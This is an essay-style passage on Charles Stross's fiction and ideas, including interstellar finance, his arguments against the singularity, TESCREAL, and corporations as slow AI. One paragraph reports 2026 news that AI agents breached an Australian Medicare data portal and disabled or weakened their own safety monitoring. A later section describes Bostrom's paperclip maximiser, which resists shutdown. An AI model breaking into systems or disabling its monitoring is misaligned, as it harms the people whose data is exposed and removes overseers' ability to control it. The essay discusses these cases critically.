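In 1978 the economist Paul Krugman, then a young professor at Yale, worked on a related problem to cheer himself up. *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman, 2010) considers goods that travel close to the speed of light. Less time passes on the ship than on the planets, so a merchant needs to know which clock to use when calculating interest.

Suppose a ship carries goods worth 100 to a planet eight light-years away at 80 percent of the speed of light. The voyage takes ten years by the planets' clocks and six by the ship's. At 5 percent interest, 100 grows to 163 in ten years but only to 134 in six. Krugman argues that the goods must fetch 163, because the merchant could have bought a bond at home that would be worth 163 when the ship arrived, however much time had passed on board. Krugman's own example is a round trip, which here would take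 twenty years and have to return 265.

Krugman's second result is that competition should make interest rates equal on both planets. An investor can ship goods to the other planet, hold the proceeds in bonds there for some years, and then bring goods home. If those bonds paid more than bonds at home, investors would keep doing this until the difference disappeared. Both results assume that the planets don't move relative to each other, which Scientific American's *Krugman's Theory of Interstellar Trade* calls reasonable for real stars. Krugman also assumes, as a joke about his profession, that investors can predict prices perfectly over any length of time.

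Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008) discusses whether somebody could leave a penny in the bank, take a very fast flight and come home a billionaire. Under Krugman's rule, they could if the bank survived. At 5 percent interest, a penny takes about 519 years to become a billion dollars, and a fast enough ship could make that feel like a week to the traveller.

Stross's starships are too slow for time dilation to matter. On a voyage to Alpha Centauri, the ship's clock would fall only about eight days behind. But a mind travelling by laser experiences no time. Krina spent more than a decade travelling to Dojima without ageing, and under Krugman's rule any interest on her savings would have kept accumulating.

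Krugman read an advance copy of the novel in 2013 and called it by far the best thing anyone had written on interstellar finance, "partly because" he knew of nothing else on the subject. Hanson noted that the economist Alex Tabarrok had also praised its economics. Hanson couldn't find any criticism of it, so he wrote his own in *Financing Starships* on Overcoming Bias.

### Whether slow money would hold its value

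Strange Horizons gives the novel's case for the stability of slow money. Since every transaction takes years, its owner can trust that nothing will get out of control before the news arrives. But slow settlement only delays the consequences of bad news. If a colony ten light-years away fails, its creditors hear about it ten years later and may need another thirty to sell their claims. Those claims can lose value in the meantime, just as a house that takes a year to sell can lose half its value during that year. Economic Science Fiction suggests that slow money may sound stable mainly because readers associate instability with very fast computer trading.

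Inflation seems a smaller danger than many people doubting the debts behind slow money at once. If the colonies' total debt triples every thousand years, as in the example, the supply of slow money grows by about 0.11 percent a year, and the number of worlds that use it grows just as fast. But Krina says the system is always close to a liquidity crisis, in which people have assets but can't turn them into money when they need to. She also mentions a "great Atlantis depression" more than two thousand years earlier, so the currency has already been through at least one crash.

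### Whether anyone would lend

Krina gives the interest rate on slow money as 0.001 percent and says that it "really racks up over a few centuries". If that is an annual rate, she is wrong, because a loan of 100 would grow only to 100.30 in 300 years and take about 69,000 years to double. A daily rate of 0.001 percent, which is still only about 0.4 percent a year, fits her remark better because it would roughly triple the debt in 300 years.

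Her own dealings suggest that people in Dojima expect much higher returns. A dealer who pays 8 percent of a coin's value and collects the full amount 32 years later earns about 8 percent a year. The beacon station's monopoly probably explains some of that, since she calls the rate usurious. Even so, nobody who could buy coins on those terms would lend to a colony at 0.001 percent. Krugman's second result suggests that the difference should shrink as investors move their money, but that result depends on two-way trade between planets and confident forecasts, both of which are scarce in Dojima.

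Hanson suggests that the low rate may reflect where the debt is repaid as well as when. Delivering anything to the frontier is very expensive, so a lender who wants to be paid there might accept little or no interest, while still demanding a good return on a loan repaid at home.

He finds other parts of the scheme harder to accept. The settled systems in the novel still have plenty of room to grow, so money invested at home should easily earn more than money invested in a ship that takes centuries to arrive. He also expects emigrants to pay for their passage, because they would be leaving crowded worlds for empty ones. They could pay in their home system, where the investors live, so nobody would need a special currency. A commenter replies that the novel's old worlds aren't crowded, and that immigrants risk everything on a colony that may fail. The commenter adds that start-ups also have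 to offer talented people bonuses and shares.

A colony might not have to pay much for skills, however. The Goodreads reviewer points out that minds can be copied, so a few people willing to sell unlimited copies of themselves could lower what everyone else could charge. The same thing happened to the uploads in *Accelerando*. Transmitting a mind would still take a lot of laser power, but the colony could then make more copies itself. Much of the debt in *Neptune's Brood* therefore depends on people ten light-years away respecting the copyright on a mind.

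The novel includes one kind of lender who might accept a poor return. A character remarks that only founding a new solar system or two could use up the greatest fortunes. Somebody that rich, with thousands of years to live, may care more about owning a world than about earning interest.

Even this lender would want to know why a colony would ever repay. Krina says no one can profit from an interstellar war, so creditors can't seize what a colony owes them. Creditors of governments on Earth have a similar problem, because no court can force a country to pay its foreign debts. In 1981 the economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz explained that countries often pay anyway because, if they default, they may be unable to borrow when they next need to. That threat would work on a young colony, which needs its neighbours' minds and designs. But Krina says colonies tend to avoid further borrowing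 once they are stable, so the threat is weakest when they can best afford to pay.

A mature colony still has one strong reason to stay on good terms with the banks. It needs other star systems to sign its transactions so that it can collect from colonies of its own. That reason disappears once there are no stars left to settle. The last generation of colonies would have the least to lose by defaulting, and lenders who foresaw this would stop lending to them. The generation before would then have nobody to pass its debts to, so the trouble could begin long before the last star was settled.

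### Graeber and inherited debt

Stross was halfway through his first draft when he read *Debt: The First 5,000 Years*, by the anthropologist David Graeber. The book led him to throw out half of what he had written and gave him a way to explain why people would found colonies. Graeber (2011) argues that debt came before coins, and that the usual story, in which people invented money because barter was inconvenient, is wrong. In his account, people in small communities kept track of what they owed each other, and barter appeared mostly where people had been used to money and could no longer get it. In the novel, too, the colonies' debts come first, and slow money is made from them.

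Graeber also describes how earlier societies limited the harm debt could do. Mesopotamian kings cancelled debts, biblical law provided for regular jubilees, and Islamic and Church law restricted lending. He thought modern institutions mainly protect creditors instead. Stross's future has gone further in that direction. Nobody rules both a colony and a bank ten light-years away, so nobody can cancel the debts between them as a king could when he ruled both debtor and creditor.

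The libertarian reviewer Stoddard (2013) objects to the claims in *Neptune's Brood* that debt is slavery and that any society which enforces debts will have a repressive government. He argues that a free society would then have no borrowing at all. His objection to those claims is fair, but the book's examples support a narrower one. Krina never agreed to her debt, and colonists who came into existence after their colony's founders had borrowed never agreed to theirs. One can object to debts like these without objecting to a loan between willing adults.

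Stross has said that he couldn't write an ending that rejected inherited debt without "getting all preachy on a soapbox". He also ran out of time, and he apologized for the ending he wrote. In it, a technological breakthrough destroys the slow-money economy but lets people keep traveling between the stars. Strange Horizons points out that without this breakthrough, abolishing slow money would probably have ended colonization too.

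## Stross's case against the singularity

Readers of *Accelerando* used to email Stross assuming he was "some kind of fire-breathing extropian zealot". He answered them in a June 2011 blog essay, "Three arguments against the singularity". His short answer was that Santa Claus doesn't exist, and his longer one covered superhuman AI, uploading and the possibility that we already live in a simulation. He later argued that belief in the singularity is a kind of religion, and in 2025 he predicted that the AI bubble was about to burst.

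### Whether he changed his mind

Stross's views had changed less than his correspondents thought. In 2003 he already called himself only a fellow-traveller of the extropians and doubted that hardware would keep improving. One participant in Lebkowsky's discussion that year had particularly enjoyed *Singularity Sky* as a parody of the extropians. Stross was evidently happy to write about things he doubted. In December 2011 he told Locus that he and Cory Doctorow were finishing *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel set after a singularity, and in the same interview he listed AI among the stock ideas of science fiction that "may not actually ever exist".

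The 2011 essay didn't completely reject the singularity either. Stross admitted that he couldn't prove there would be no "hard take-off", in which an AI of human ability rapidly improves itself into something like a god. A reader of *Stross on Singularity*, Robin Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, quotes him as saying, "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen." He was just "deathly tired" of enthusiasts who wanted to know exactly when they could upload.

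Stross did change his mind about uploading, or at least about how easy it would be. In a 2013 reply to a reader, which a commenter on Frontpage quotes, he said *Accelerando* "takes a rather naively can-do approach to uploading". He also became more critical of the extropians. In 2003 he did not object to their goals, but by 2023 he was calling the assumptions behind such projects "misguided and crankish".

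Since 2013, Stross has consistently denied that *Accelerando* is optimistic. He wrote that year that horrible things happen behind "what looks like a Panglossian techno-optimist novel". In May 2026, posting on Hacker News as cstross, he told readers never to let anyone call it techno-optimistic or pro-AI. He made these statements years after publication, but the starving plants and out-competed humans were in the book from the start. The statements don't show whether he expected a singularity, since he could think one would be terrible and still think it likely.

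### Why nobody would build a machine with a will of its own

The essay's first argument is about what people want from machines:

1. Engineers who follow Vinge's programme reach superhuman AI by way of AI equivalent to a human.
2. Human intelligence grew out of the human body, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive.
3. Much of what comes with it would be a nuisance in a machine, including sleep, laziness, emotional instability and motives of its own.
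4. People who pay for machines want work from them, so they will leave these things out.
5. Human-equivalent AI is therefore unlikely, and so is superhuman AI.

Stross didn't want a self-driving car that argued about where to go, or an abandoned software project that sued him for maintenance. He also expected ethical objections to creating conscious programs, because switching one off may be murder, and breeding them by discarding the failures may be genocide. He thought governments might restrict this research as they restrict research on human embryos. But restrictions don't always stop research. Britain, for example, has licensed work on human embryos since 1990.

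Stross uses "human-equivalent" in two senses. In the first step of his argument it has to mean as capable as a human, but in the third and fourth it means like a human in temperament. A machine that did research as well as a person, without needing sleep or getting moody, would please the customers Stross describes and would also be the machine Vinge had in mind. A commenter on the essay similarly objected that Stross had considered only AI built on a human template. Hanson thought most thoughtful believers would agree that designers would make AI helpful and leave out human failings. That design choice has little bearing on when AI will arrive or how fast it will improve. Two of Vinge's four routes also begin with people, who already have wills of their own.

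Stross argued that even if an intelligent machine must be conscious, engineers could focus its sense of self on the human it serves, so that it experiences that person's needs as its own. Some people with brain damage similarly project their sense of self onto an outside object. Stross took the idea from the novelist Karl Schroeder and used it in his own novel *Rule 34* (2011). He thought such an AI would be no more likely to turn on its human than people are to shoot themselves in the head, and he dismissed the possibility that it would make itself superintelligent.

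The comparison with a hand is misleading, because a hand doesn't make plans. An AI devoted to curing someone's illness might well conclude that more computing power would help. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to acquire resources and improve itself. Schroeder's design also protects only the person whose needs the machine has adopted. If two neighbours each had such a machine, neither machine would have any reason of its own to care about the other neighbour.

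A reader who signed himself Simon objected to the fourth step. He said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences". The novelist Ramez Naam sided with Stross, writing in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, originally a guest post on Stross's blog, that very little work on strong AI was happening because there was no incentive for it. There is an incentive now, at least for machines that act independently. An assistant that can finish a day's job alone saves its owner more work than one that needs instructions at every step. Companies therefore compete to sell assistants that make their own decisions, though they may not want them to have wills of their own.

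### Souls and diving suits

Stross thought uploading might be possible, but expected religious believers to fight it. A successful upload would suggest that a person is a pattern of connections in the brain, with no need for an immortal soul. People who believe their dead relatives are in heaven would not give up that belief easily, and he predicted "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading became widespread.

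His readers were less sure. One pointed out that plenty of people accept modern medicine and still go on pilgrimages to Lourdes. Another, who believes in an immortal soul, wrote that Christianity has no fundamental problem with intelligent beings that lack one. An unsigned reply, probably by Stross, says that believers will object either way, because uploading kills people if the copy has no soul and traps the soul in a box away from God if it moves across.

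Uploading may go ahead even if most believers object. To stop it, they would have to win in every country that could develop it, including those such as China and Japan where belief in a Christian heaven is rare. A ban in one country would also give its rivals an advantage, as Vinge had argued about bans on automation. But even without a ban, opponents could do a lot of damage, for example by cutting off the electricity that uploads need to run. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* points out that people who went through a singularity would still have to protect their physical necessities from "outraged humanity".

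The other half of this argument is about bodies. Stross quotes Moravec's essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1993), which compares an uploaded human among streamlined AIs to someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. The upload has to spend computing resources on simulating a body and translating everything around it into familiar objects, so it has a strong economic reason to give up both. Stross also thought that people's inborn attachment to living things would keep drawing uploads back to the real world, or to a good imitation of it.

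Sirhan says much the same in *Accelerando* when he explains why uploads can't retrain as seagulls. In the novel, this is why ordinary humans lose out in a singularity, but in his essay Stross uses it as a reason to doubt that uploading would matter much. Hanson agreed that unmodified uploads probably couldn't compete in the long run, but said this left open whether uploads would arrive before other powerful AI, how long they would dominate, and how different from humans the eventual winners would be. If most uploads cling to their simulated bodies, the few who give them up will have the advantage and would become posthuman.

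### Whether anyone can test the simulation argument

The third argument is about a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom. Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations that survive long enough to build enormous computers, *q* the fraction of those that choose to simulate their ancestors, and *n* the average number of ancestral histories each of them runs. There are then *pqn* simulated histories for every real one. If all histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of people who are simulated is *pqn*/(*pqn* + 1).

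If one civilization in ten survives, one survivor in a thousand runs simulations, and each of those runs a million histories, then there are 100 simulated histories for every real one, and 99 percent of people are simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations survive long enough to be able to run such simulations, almost none of the survivors run them, or people like us are almost certainly simulated.

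Stross suspected that anyone capable of simulating their ancestors wouldn't bother with any as primitive as us. Hanson replied that the small fraction who would bother must be multiplied by the vast number of descendants. The example already assumes that 999 out of every 1,000 surviving civilizations have no interest. The simulated share would fall to about 1 percent only if the interested fraction were one in ten million.

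Stross's main complaint was that people inside a simulation could never prove that they weren't in one. That is fair if the simulation's designers hide their work perfectly, but evidence can still bear on Bostrom's three possibilities. If humans began running simulations of their ancestors, that would count heavily against the first two. In any case, Vinge's prediction doesn't depend on the simulation argument, because people could build superhuman AI in a real universe too.

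Stross didn't rule out any of the three ideas, but he concluded that it was unwise to live as if they would come true in his lifetime. This is more modest than his forecast in the same essay that there would be no AI take-off, fast or slow. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen thinks a reasonable person could put the probability of human-level AI anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A sceptic might say 0.2, but 0.01 would require an insight into human thought that Nielsen doesn't think anyone has. Someone who says 0.2 can agree with Stross about how to live and still want a few people to prepare for AI, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

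### From Fyodorov to TESCREAL

A week after the essay, Stross published a blog post, "Federov's Rapture", about Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. Fyodorov wanted humanity to use science to bring all its dead back to life and to settle other planets to make room for them. Stross called Fyodorov's writings one of the taproots of extropian thought.

The LessWrong user jfm (2011) linked to the post there and wondered whether it amounted to more than guilt by association. A commenter asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. Another said that Fyodorov's religion matters only if modern transhumanists share his mistakes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work illustrates this point. He studied as a teenager in the Moscow library where Fyodorov worked, and he derived an equation that rocket engineers still use and that is correct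 whatever led him to it.

Stross later widened the comparison to a family of ideologies for which the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the intellectual historian Émile Torres had coined the acronym TESCREAL. According to AFP's 2025 interview *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross’ dark take on Silicon Valley ‘religion’*, Gebru and Torres argued in a 2024 paper that these ideologies drive the race to build AI smarter than humans. They traced the ideologies to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

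| Belief | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should free people from the limits of body, mind and lifespan |
| Extropianism | Technology can overcome human limits without end; the movement Stross knew in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | The singularity is coming, and people should work towards it or prepare for it |
| Cosmism | Humans or their successors should spread through the universe and transform it |
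| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better; here, the community around LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to find out how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now |

Stross told AFP that TESCREAL results when bright former Christians who like technology "reinvent religion". He called it "just a re-implementation of Christianity" in a LessWrong comment on *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, adding that he was raised Jewish and wanted none of it. In this parallel, a superhuman mind takes the place of God, an upload the place of the soul, and the singularity the place of the Last Judgement, with damnation for everyone if the AI turns out badly.

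Torres's life fits this account. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, and I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, also came from a Jewish family. Stross could answer that anyone who grows up in a mostly Christian country absorbs its stories, but then the theory would cover almost any Western idea about the end of the world.

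The same objection would apply to one of Stross's own claims. In "The pivot", a blog post of October 2025, he wrote that people must stop running the economy on fossil fuels or "we're all going to starve to death within a generation or so". That is also a story of judgement, with a sinful old order and a last chance to repent. Nobody should reject climate science for that reason, because the evidence for it comes from thermometers and ice cores. The singularity should likewise be judged by whether its premises are true.

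Still, the comparison with religion suggests that the believers' enthusiasm is weak evidence for a singularity, though not evidence against one. Suppose someone puts the probability of a singularity at 20 percent, and thinks a movement would have a 90 percent chance of forming around the idea if it were true and, because people love stories of salvation, an 80 percent chance if it were false. Learning that the movement exists should then raise their estimate only to 22 percent.

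Some critics go further. In a 2011 abstract included in jfm's thread, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord call believers in the singularity fideists, people who rely on faith instead of reason. One commenter replied that a fideist thinks evidence is unnecessary, whereas most singularitarians think they need evidence and have it. They may be wrong about the evidence, but that would not make them fideists.

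### The Torment Nexus talk

In November 2023 Stross gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from an internet joke about a technology company that proudly builds a device from a novel written to warn people against building it. Werdmuller (2023) quotes Stross's "heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. Stross said that these men had read cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

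Shortly after the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Stross said that the summit's "whole panicky agenda" seemed to come from stories by popular entertainers like himself. The remark appears in an extract in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023). He thought very rich people were using half-remembered fiction to manipulate investors, and that governments were making policy on privacy and face recognition under its influence. He would have preferred the rich to spend money on a better COVID vaccine than on their own immortality.

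Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in a 1965 scientific paper. He remarked there that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed how to control an ultraintelligent machine, so Stross is right that writers took up the problem early. But Good saw this as a reason to take science fiction seriously, and his argument doesn't depend on any novel. Stross is more convincing when he criticizes how rich people choose their projects, because a boyhood love of Mars stories is a bad reason to spend billions on Mars, even if the rockets work.

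### What happened to his forecasts

Stross wrote in 2011 that "what we're going to see is increasingly solicitous machines", a passage Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* quoted at the time. He expected "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". His forecast was good in several ways. He said people wanted computers that could understand ordinary language and take hints, which fairly describes modern chatbots. Companies sell them as helpers, and they mostly do what their users ask.

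Stross also wrote that with such machines "we're only at risk of disaster if we harbour self-destructive impulses". That claim looks less certain now. Fortune (October 2026), in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...", reports that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Information Age (November 2026), in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", reports that in one incident that June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News (October 2026), in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", reports that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

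If over-persistence is the right explanation, Stross may have been right that such machines would have no ambitions of their own, but wrong to think that this made them safe. An agent whose only aim is to finish its task can still break into someone else's computer to do it, even though nobody intended harm. If the explanation is wrong, the agents may have aims that nobody meant to give them, which would be worse for his forecast.

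More recently, Stross has questioned how capable AI is. In his 2025 LessWrong comment, he said today's systems are "definitely not actual intelligence-in-a-box". That December, in the blog post "Barnum's Law of CEOs", he described language models as "autocomplete on steroids" that produce something resembling an answer. He suggested that chief executives are easy to fool because much of their job is choosing between plausible arguments. He also cited a study in which programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

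"An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so text that merely resembled a proof would have failed. The result shows that an AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work there is without the human traits that Stross expected engineers to leave out. It doesn't show that Claude is conscious or has a will of its own, and one proof is not the "exponential outburst" that Stross ruled out in 2011.

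Stross made a separate financial forecast in the same LessWrong comment, posted no later than early October 2025. He called AI a hype bubble and was "pretty certain it's going to burst in the next few months". On 17 October he wrote in "The pivot" that the coming collapse would make the crashes of 2000 and 2008 "look like storms in a teacup".

It didn't happen within a few months. In July 2026, DSHR's Blog (2026) quoted an analysis that put American share prices at 41 times companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. The analysis called this "clearly in bubble territory", which supports Stross's view that shares were overpriced but also means the bubble had not burst. Then, on 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent in a day to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web (November 2026) reported in "AI stocks suffer their biggest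 sell-off in months...".

Even after that fall, the index was about 7 percent above its close of near 22,680 on the day Stross published "The pivot". By comparison, it lost 78 percent between 2000 and 2002. His timing was therefore wrong, and the fall so far is much smaller than he predicted, though prices may fall further.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that AI shares are worth their price, because a company can build something remarkable and still lose its investors' money if a rival sells the same thing for less. But a crash would not show that the technology is useless. The LessWrong poster made a similar point to Stross, replying that the dot-com crash hadn't stopped the internet from dominating the market later. Stross had his own example in Datacash, the internet start-up where he was working out his notice when the bubble burst. He told the WELL in 2003 that, much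 to his surprise, it was still going.

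## Corporations as slow AI

Stross describes corporations as slow AI, meaning artificial agents that pursue their own goals at human speed. He doubts that anyone will want a machine with a will of its own, but he thinks people have long lived with something similar in corporations. *Accelerando* already had self-aware companies. Stross applied the idea to real companies in "Invaders from Mars", a December 2010 blog post, and developed it in a talk seven years later.

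### From alien invaders to old AI

In "Invaders from Mars", Stross tried to explain why so many voters feel powerless. According to *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation* (Frase, 2010), he blamed the legal recognition of corporations as persons and their subsequent capture of democratic politics through open and disguised bribery. In a passage quoted by the blogger ayjay, Stross compared a corporation to a hive. Workers join and leave, but while they belong, they put its goals before their own. Those goals are to grow, make a profit and avoid pain, which for a corporation means lawsuits, prosecution or a fall in the share price. Stross concluded that "we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion".

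Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) pairs that conclusion with a reply from the economist Paul Krugman, who thought Stross had it backwards. Krugman saw greedy individuals in the financial crisis use companies to enrich themselves, often ruining the companies, as at Lehman Brothers and AIG. Frase liked the post but thought its real target was capitalism. In Marx's account, an owner turns money into goods and goods into more money without end, because anyone who stops will lose out to those who continue. A sole trader with no legal company would feel the same pressure.

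The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers similarly argued that corporations are intelligent agents (Kuipers, 2012). He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small, and that it was more useful to settle the rights and responsibilities of the artificial agents that already exist. The Space Review reported that at another event, Stross said he was less worried about AI enslaving people than about other people using it "to take away our agency", and mused that joint stock corporations might already behave as an AI would.

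By December 2017, Stross was describing corporations as AIs instead of aliens. That month he gave the talk "Dude, you broke the Future!" at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly meeting of hackers, in Leipzig. In the abstract to the published text, he warned that science fiction writers tend to take stories of progress at face value without asking whose agenda those stories serve (Stross, 2018).

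In the talk, Stross dated the invention of artificial intelligence to somewhere between 1553 and 1844. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let anyone register a company for a fee, where founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross read out an eighteenth-century definition of a corporation by the lawyer Stewart Kyd and asked his audience whether it sounded like a piece of software. Kyd defined a corporation as a collection of individuals with "perpetual succession under an artificial form" and the capacity to act, in several respects, as an individual.

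### The paperclip maximiser

Stross took his main comparison from a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom described in 2003. A paperclip maximiser is a superhuman AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It improves itself so that it can make more, and it stops people from switching it off because it could then make none. It may understand that its makers only wanted some office supplies, but its goal gives it no reason to care. Eventually it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, though it bears them no malice. Bostrom argued that great intelligence doesn't guarantee sensible goals, and that a harmless-sounding goal can be disastrous if a capable enough machine pursues it without limit.

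Elon Musk had warned about machines of this kind, and Stross suggested that he look at his own companies. Tesla is a battery maximiser, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats. SpaceX maximises the payload it puts into orbit, and SolarCity maximised solar panels. Every company also has an underlying, unstated goal of bringing in revenue. It usually does this by pursuing its stated goal, but sometimes it is easier to change its environment, for instance by lobbying for a favourable law.

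Stross also gives reasons why the people inside companies don't prevent this. A company that fails to make money goes bankrupt or is bought by a bigger one, so the companies that survive put revenue first, whatever their staff would prefer. Staff are also replaceable, much like the cells of a body. A company keeps each person only as long as software can't do the job more efficiently, and even a chief executive has to go if he becomes a liability, as happened to the film producer Harvey Weinstein that autumn. If all this is right, people have lived for the past two centuries among powerful artificial agents with badly chosen goals, and that history should give some idea of what to expect from the next kind.

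### Cars, cookies and taxis

Stross's longest example from that record is the car. Cars need petrol stations and pipelines, which need oil, which he linked to a permanent army in Iraq. They also need roads, jaywalking laws and towns spread out in a way that suits drivers but makes buses and trams impractical. He thought the car industry, together with oil, road building and insurance, made up an ecosystem of paperclip maximisers, though he didn't call the car industry one on its own. Road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year, a toll he compared to the First World War. The war killed around two million soldiers a year, more than the roads do, but it ended. Companies aren't responsible for the whole road toll, because people like driving, and state-owned factories in the Soviet bloc built cars as well.

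Stross also gave regulators credit for making cars safer. In the 1930s, indicators and brakes on all four wheels were optional extras, and cars of the 1970s had no crumple zones. In the United States, deaths per mile driven fell by more than 80 percent between 1950 and 2017. So governments can restrain an industry like carmaking, though it took them decades.

Stross thought regulation fails in two main ways. One is capture, when an industry gains control of its own regulator. A government needs experts to regulate a complex technology, and most of them have worked in the industry. Ajit Pai, who ran the American communications regulator when it voted to abolish net neutrality, had been a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon. The other is lag, when regulation arrives too late. The European rule that makes websites warn visitors about cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but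 it arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. The European Court of Justice took until 2017 to decide that Uber was a taxi service. By then Uber had spent eight years subsidizing its drivers to undercut other firms, long enough that competing taxi drivers could go hungry.

If the law can barely keep up with companies, it will do worse against software that changes faster. Stross said he had no answer to this. He noted that governments had banned useful technologies before, such as leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, because of their side effects. He also wanted outside oversight of how Facebook and Twitter choose what to show people. Because companies don't usually have morals, he asked programmers to bring their own to work, even if only the Golden Rule.

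He then named four technologies that worried him: propaganda aimed at individual voters, faked video, apps tuned to be addictive, and apps that could direct a mob to its victims. None of them needs a superhuman mind. He predicted that by 2027 nobody would be able to trust a video without a cryptographic signature from the camera. This was a good forecast, since by late 2025 anyone with a phone could make convincing fakes, but he could have made it from the progress of neural networks without knowing anything about the history of companies.

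### Whether a corporation is an agent

People who compare corporations to AI often treat three claims as one: that corporations are agents, that they are more intelligent than any human, and that the harm they do is a guide to the harm machines will do. Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), which Stross attacked at length in Leipzig, is a good test case for these claims because leaked documents show how it made some of its decisions.

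In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking of posts to favour those that friends and relatives would discuss. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company's researchers had found the new ranking rewarded outrage. The researchers proposed changes, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, resisted some of them because he worried that people would use Facebook less. Facebook disputed the newspaper's account. This fits Stross's description well, since the company kept its goal even though some of its employees wanted to change course.

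It fits Krugman's description too, because the decision was one man's. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so nobody can replace him like a worn-out cell. The company's virtual-reality division lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024, and its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, but he kept his job. Stross allowed for this by saying companies have several goals at once, including the wishes of "whoever is currently in the driving seat". But a theory that allows for revenue, expansion, the official purpose and the boss's wishes can explain almost any decision after the fact.

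Companies also don't try to preserve themselves as an agent with its own interests might. Stross called corporations cannibals, but in 2022 Twitter's directors sued Elon Musk to make him complete a takeover that would end the company's independence, because he had offered its shareholders a good price.

In The Economist in June 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy to shoggoths, the shapeless monsters of H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. They took the image from an internet meme that depicts a language model as a shoggoth behind a smiling mask. They wrote that "we've lived among shoggoths for centuries", a line that Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* quotes. They dated the true singularity to the industrial revolution.

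Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, explains that these systems all condense more knowledge than any person could hold into something simple enough to use. A company that makes car batteries needs to know only what lithium costs, not how it is mined. Language models do something similar with text. Farrell doesn't think any of these systems is intelligent or can make its own choices, although people caught up in them often feel they face a hostile mind. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Shalizi still held that markets, bureaucracies and current AI all lack intentions.

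This account covers cases that Stross's leaves out. The economist Brad DeLong, who now also uses the term "slow-AIs" for markets and bureaucracies, cites the body counts that American officials used to measure progress in Vietnam (DeLong, 2025, in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*). No company set that target, and nobody made a profit from meeting it. But Stross can accept all this and still call Facebook an agent, because the word can be useful without implying a mind. A chess program has no intentions either, and the best way to predict its next move is to ask what would help it win. The assumption that Facebook will show people whatever keeps them looking at advertisements predicts much of what it does, though not the $58 billion.

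### Whether it is more intelligent than a human

Someone in Leipzig asked Stross whether he meant literally that corporations were AIs. "Almost literally," he said, citing the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages so well that people outside think the room understands them. Stross saw little difference between software that follows rules and a building full of people who follow them. But Searle's point was that nobody in the room understands the messages, whereas employees usually understand their work and so can object to it.

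Even if a corporation is a kind of AI, it may not be superhuman. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses Bostrom's distinction between minds that think faster than humans, minds that think better, and collectives that achieve more by combining many minds. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing group.

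*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on the AI reference site Arbital, explains where combining minds helps. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than choose its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. According to the article, business strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner.

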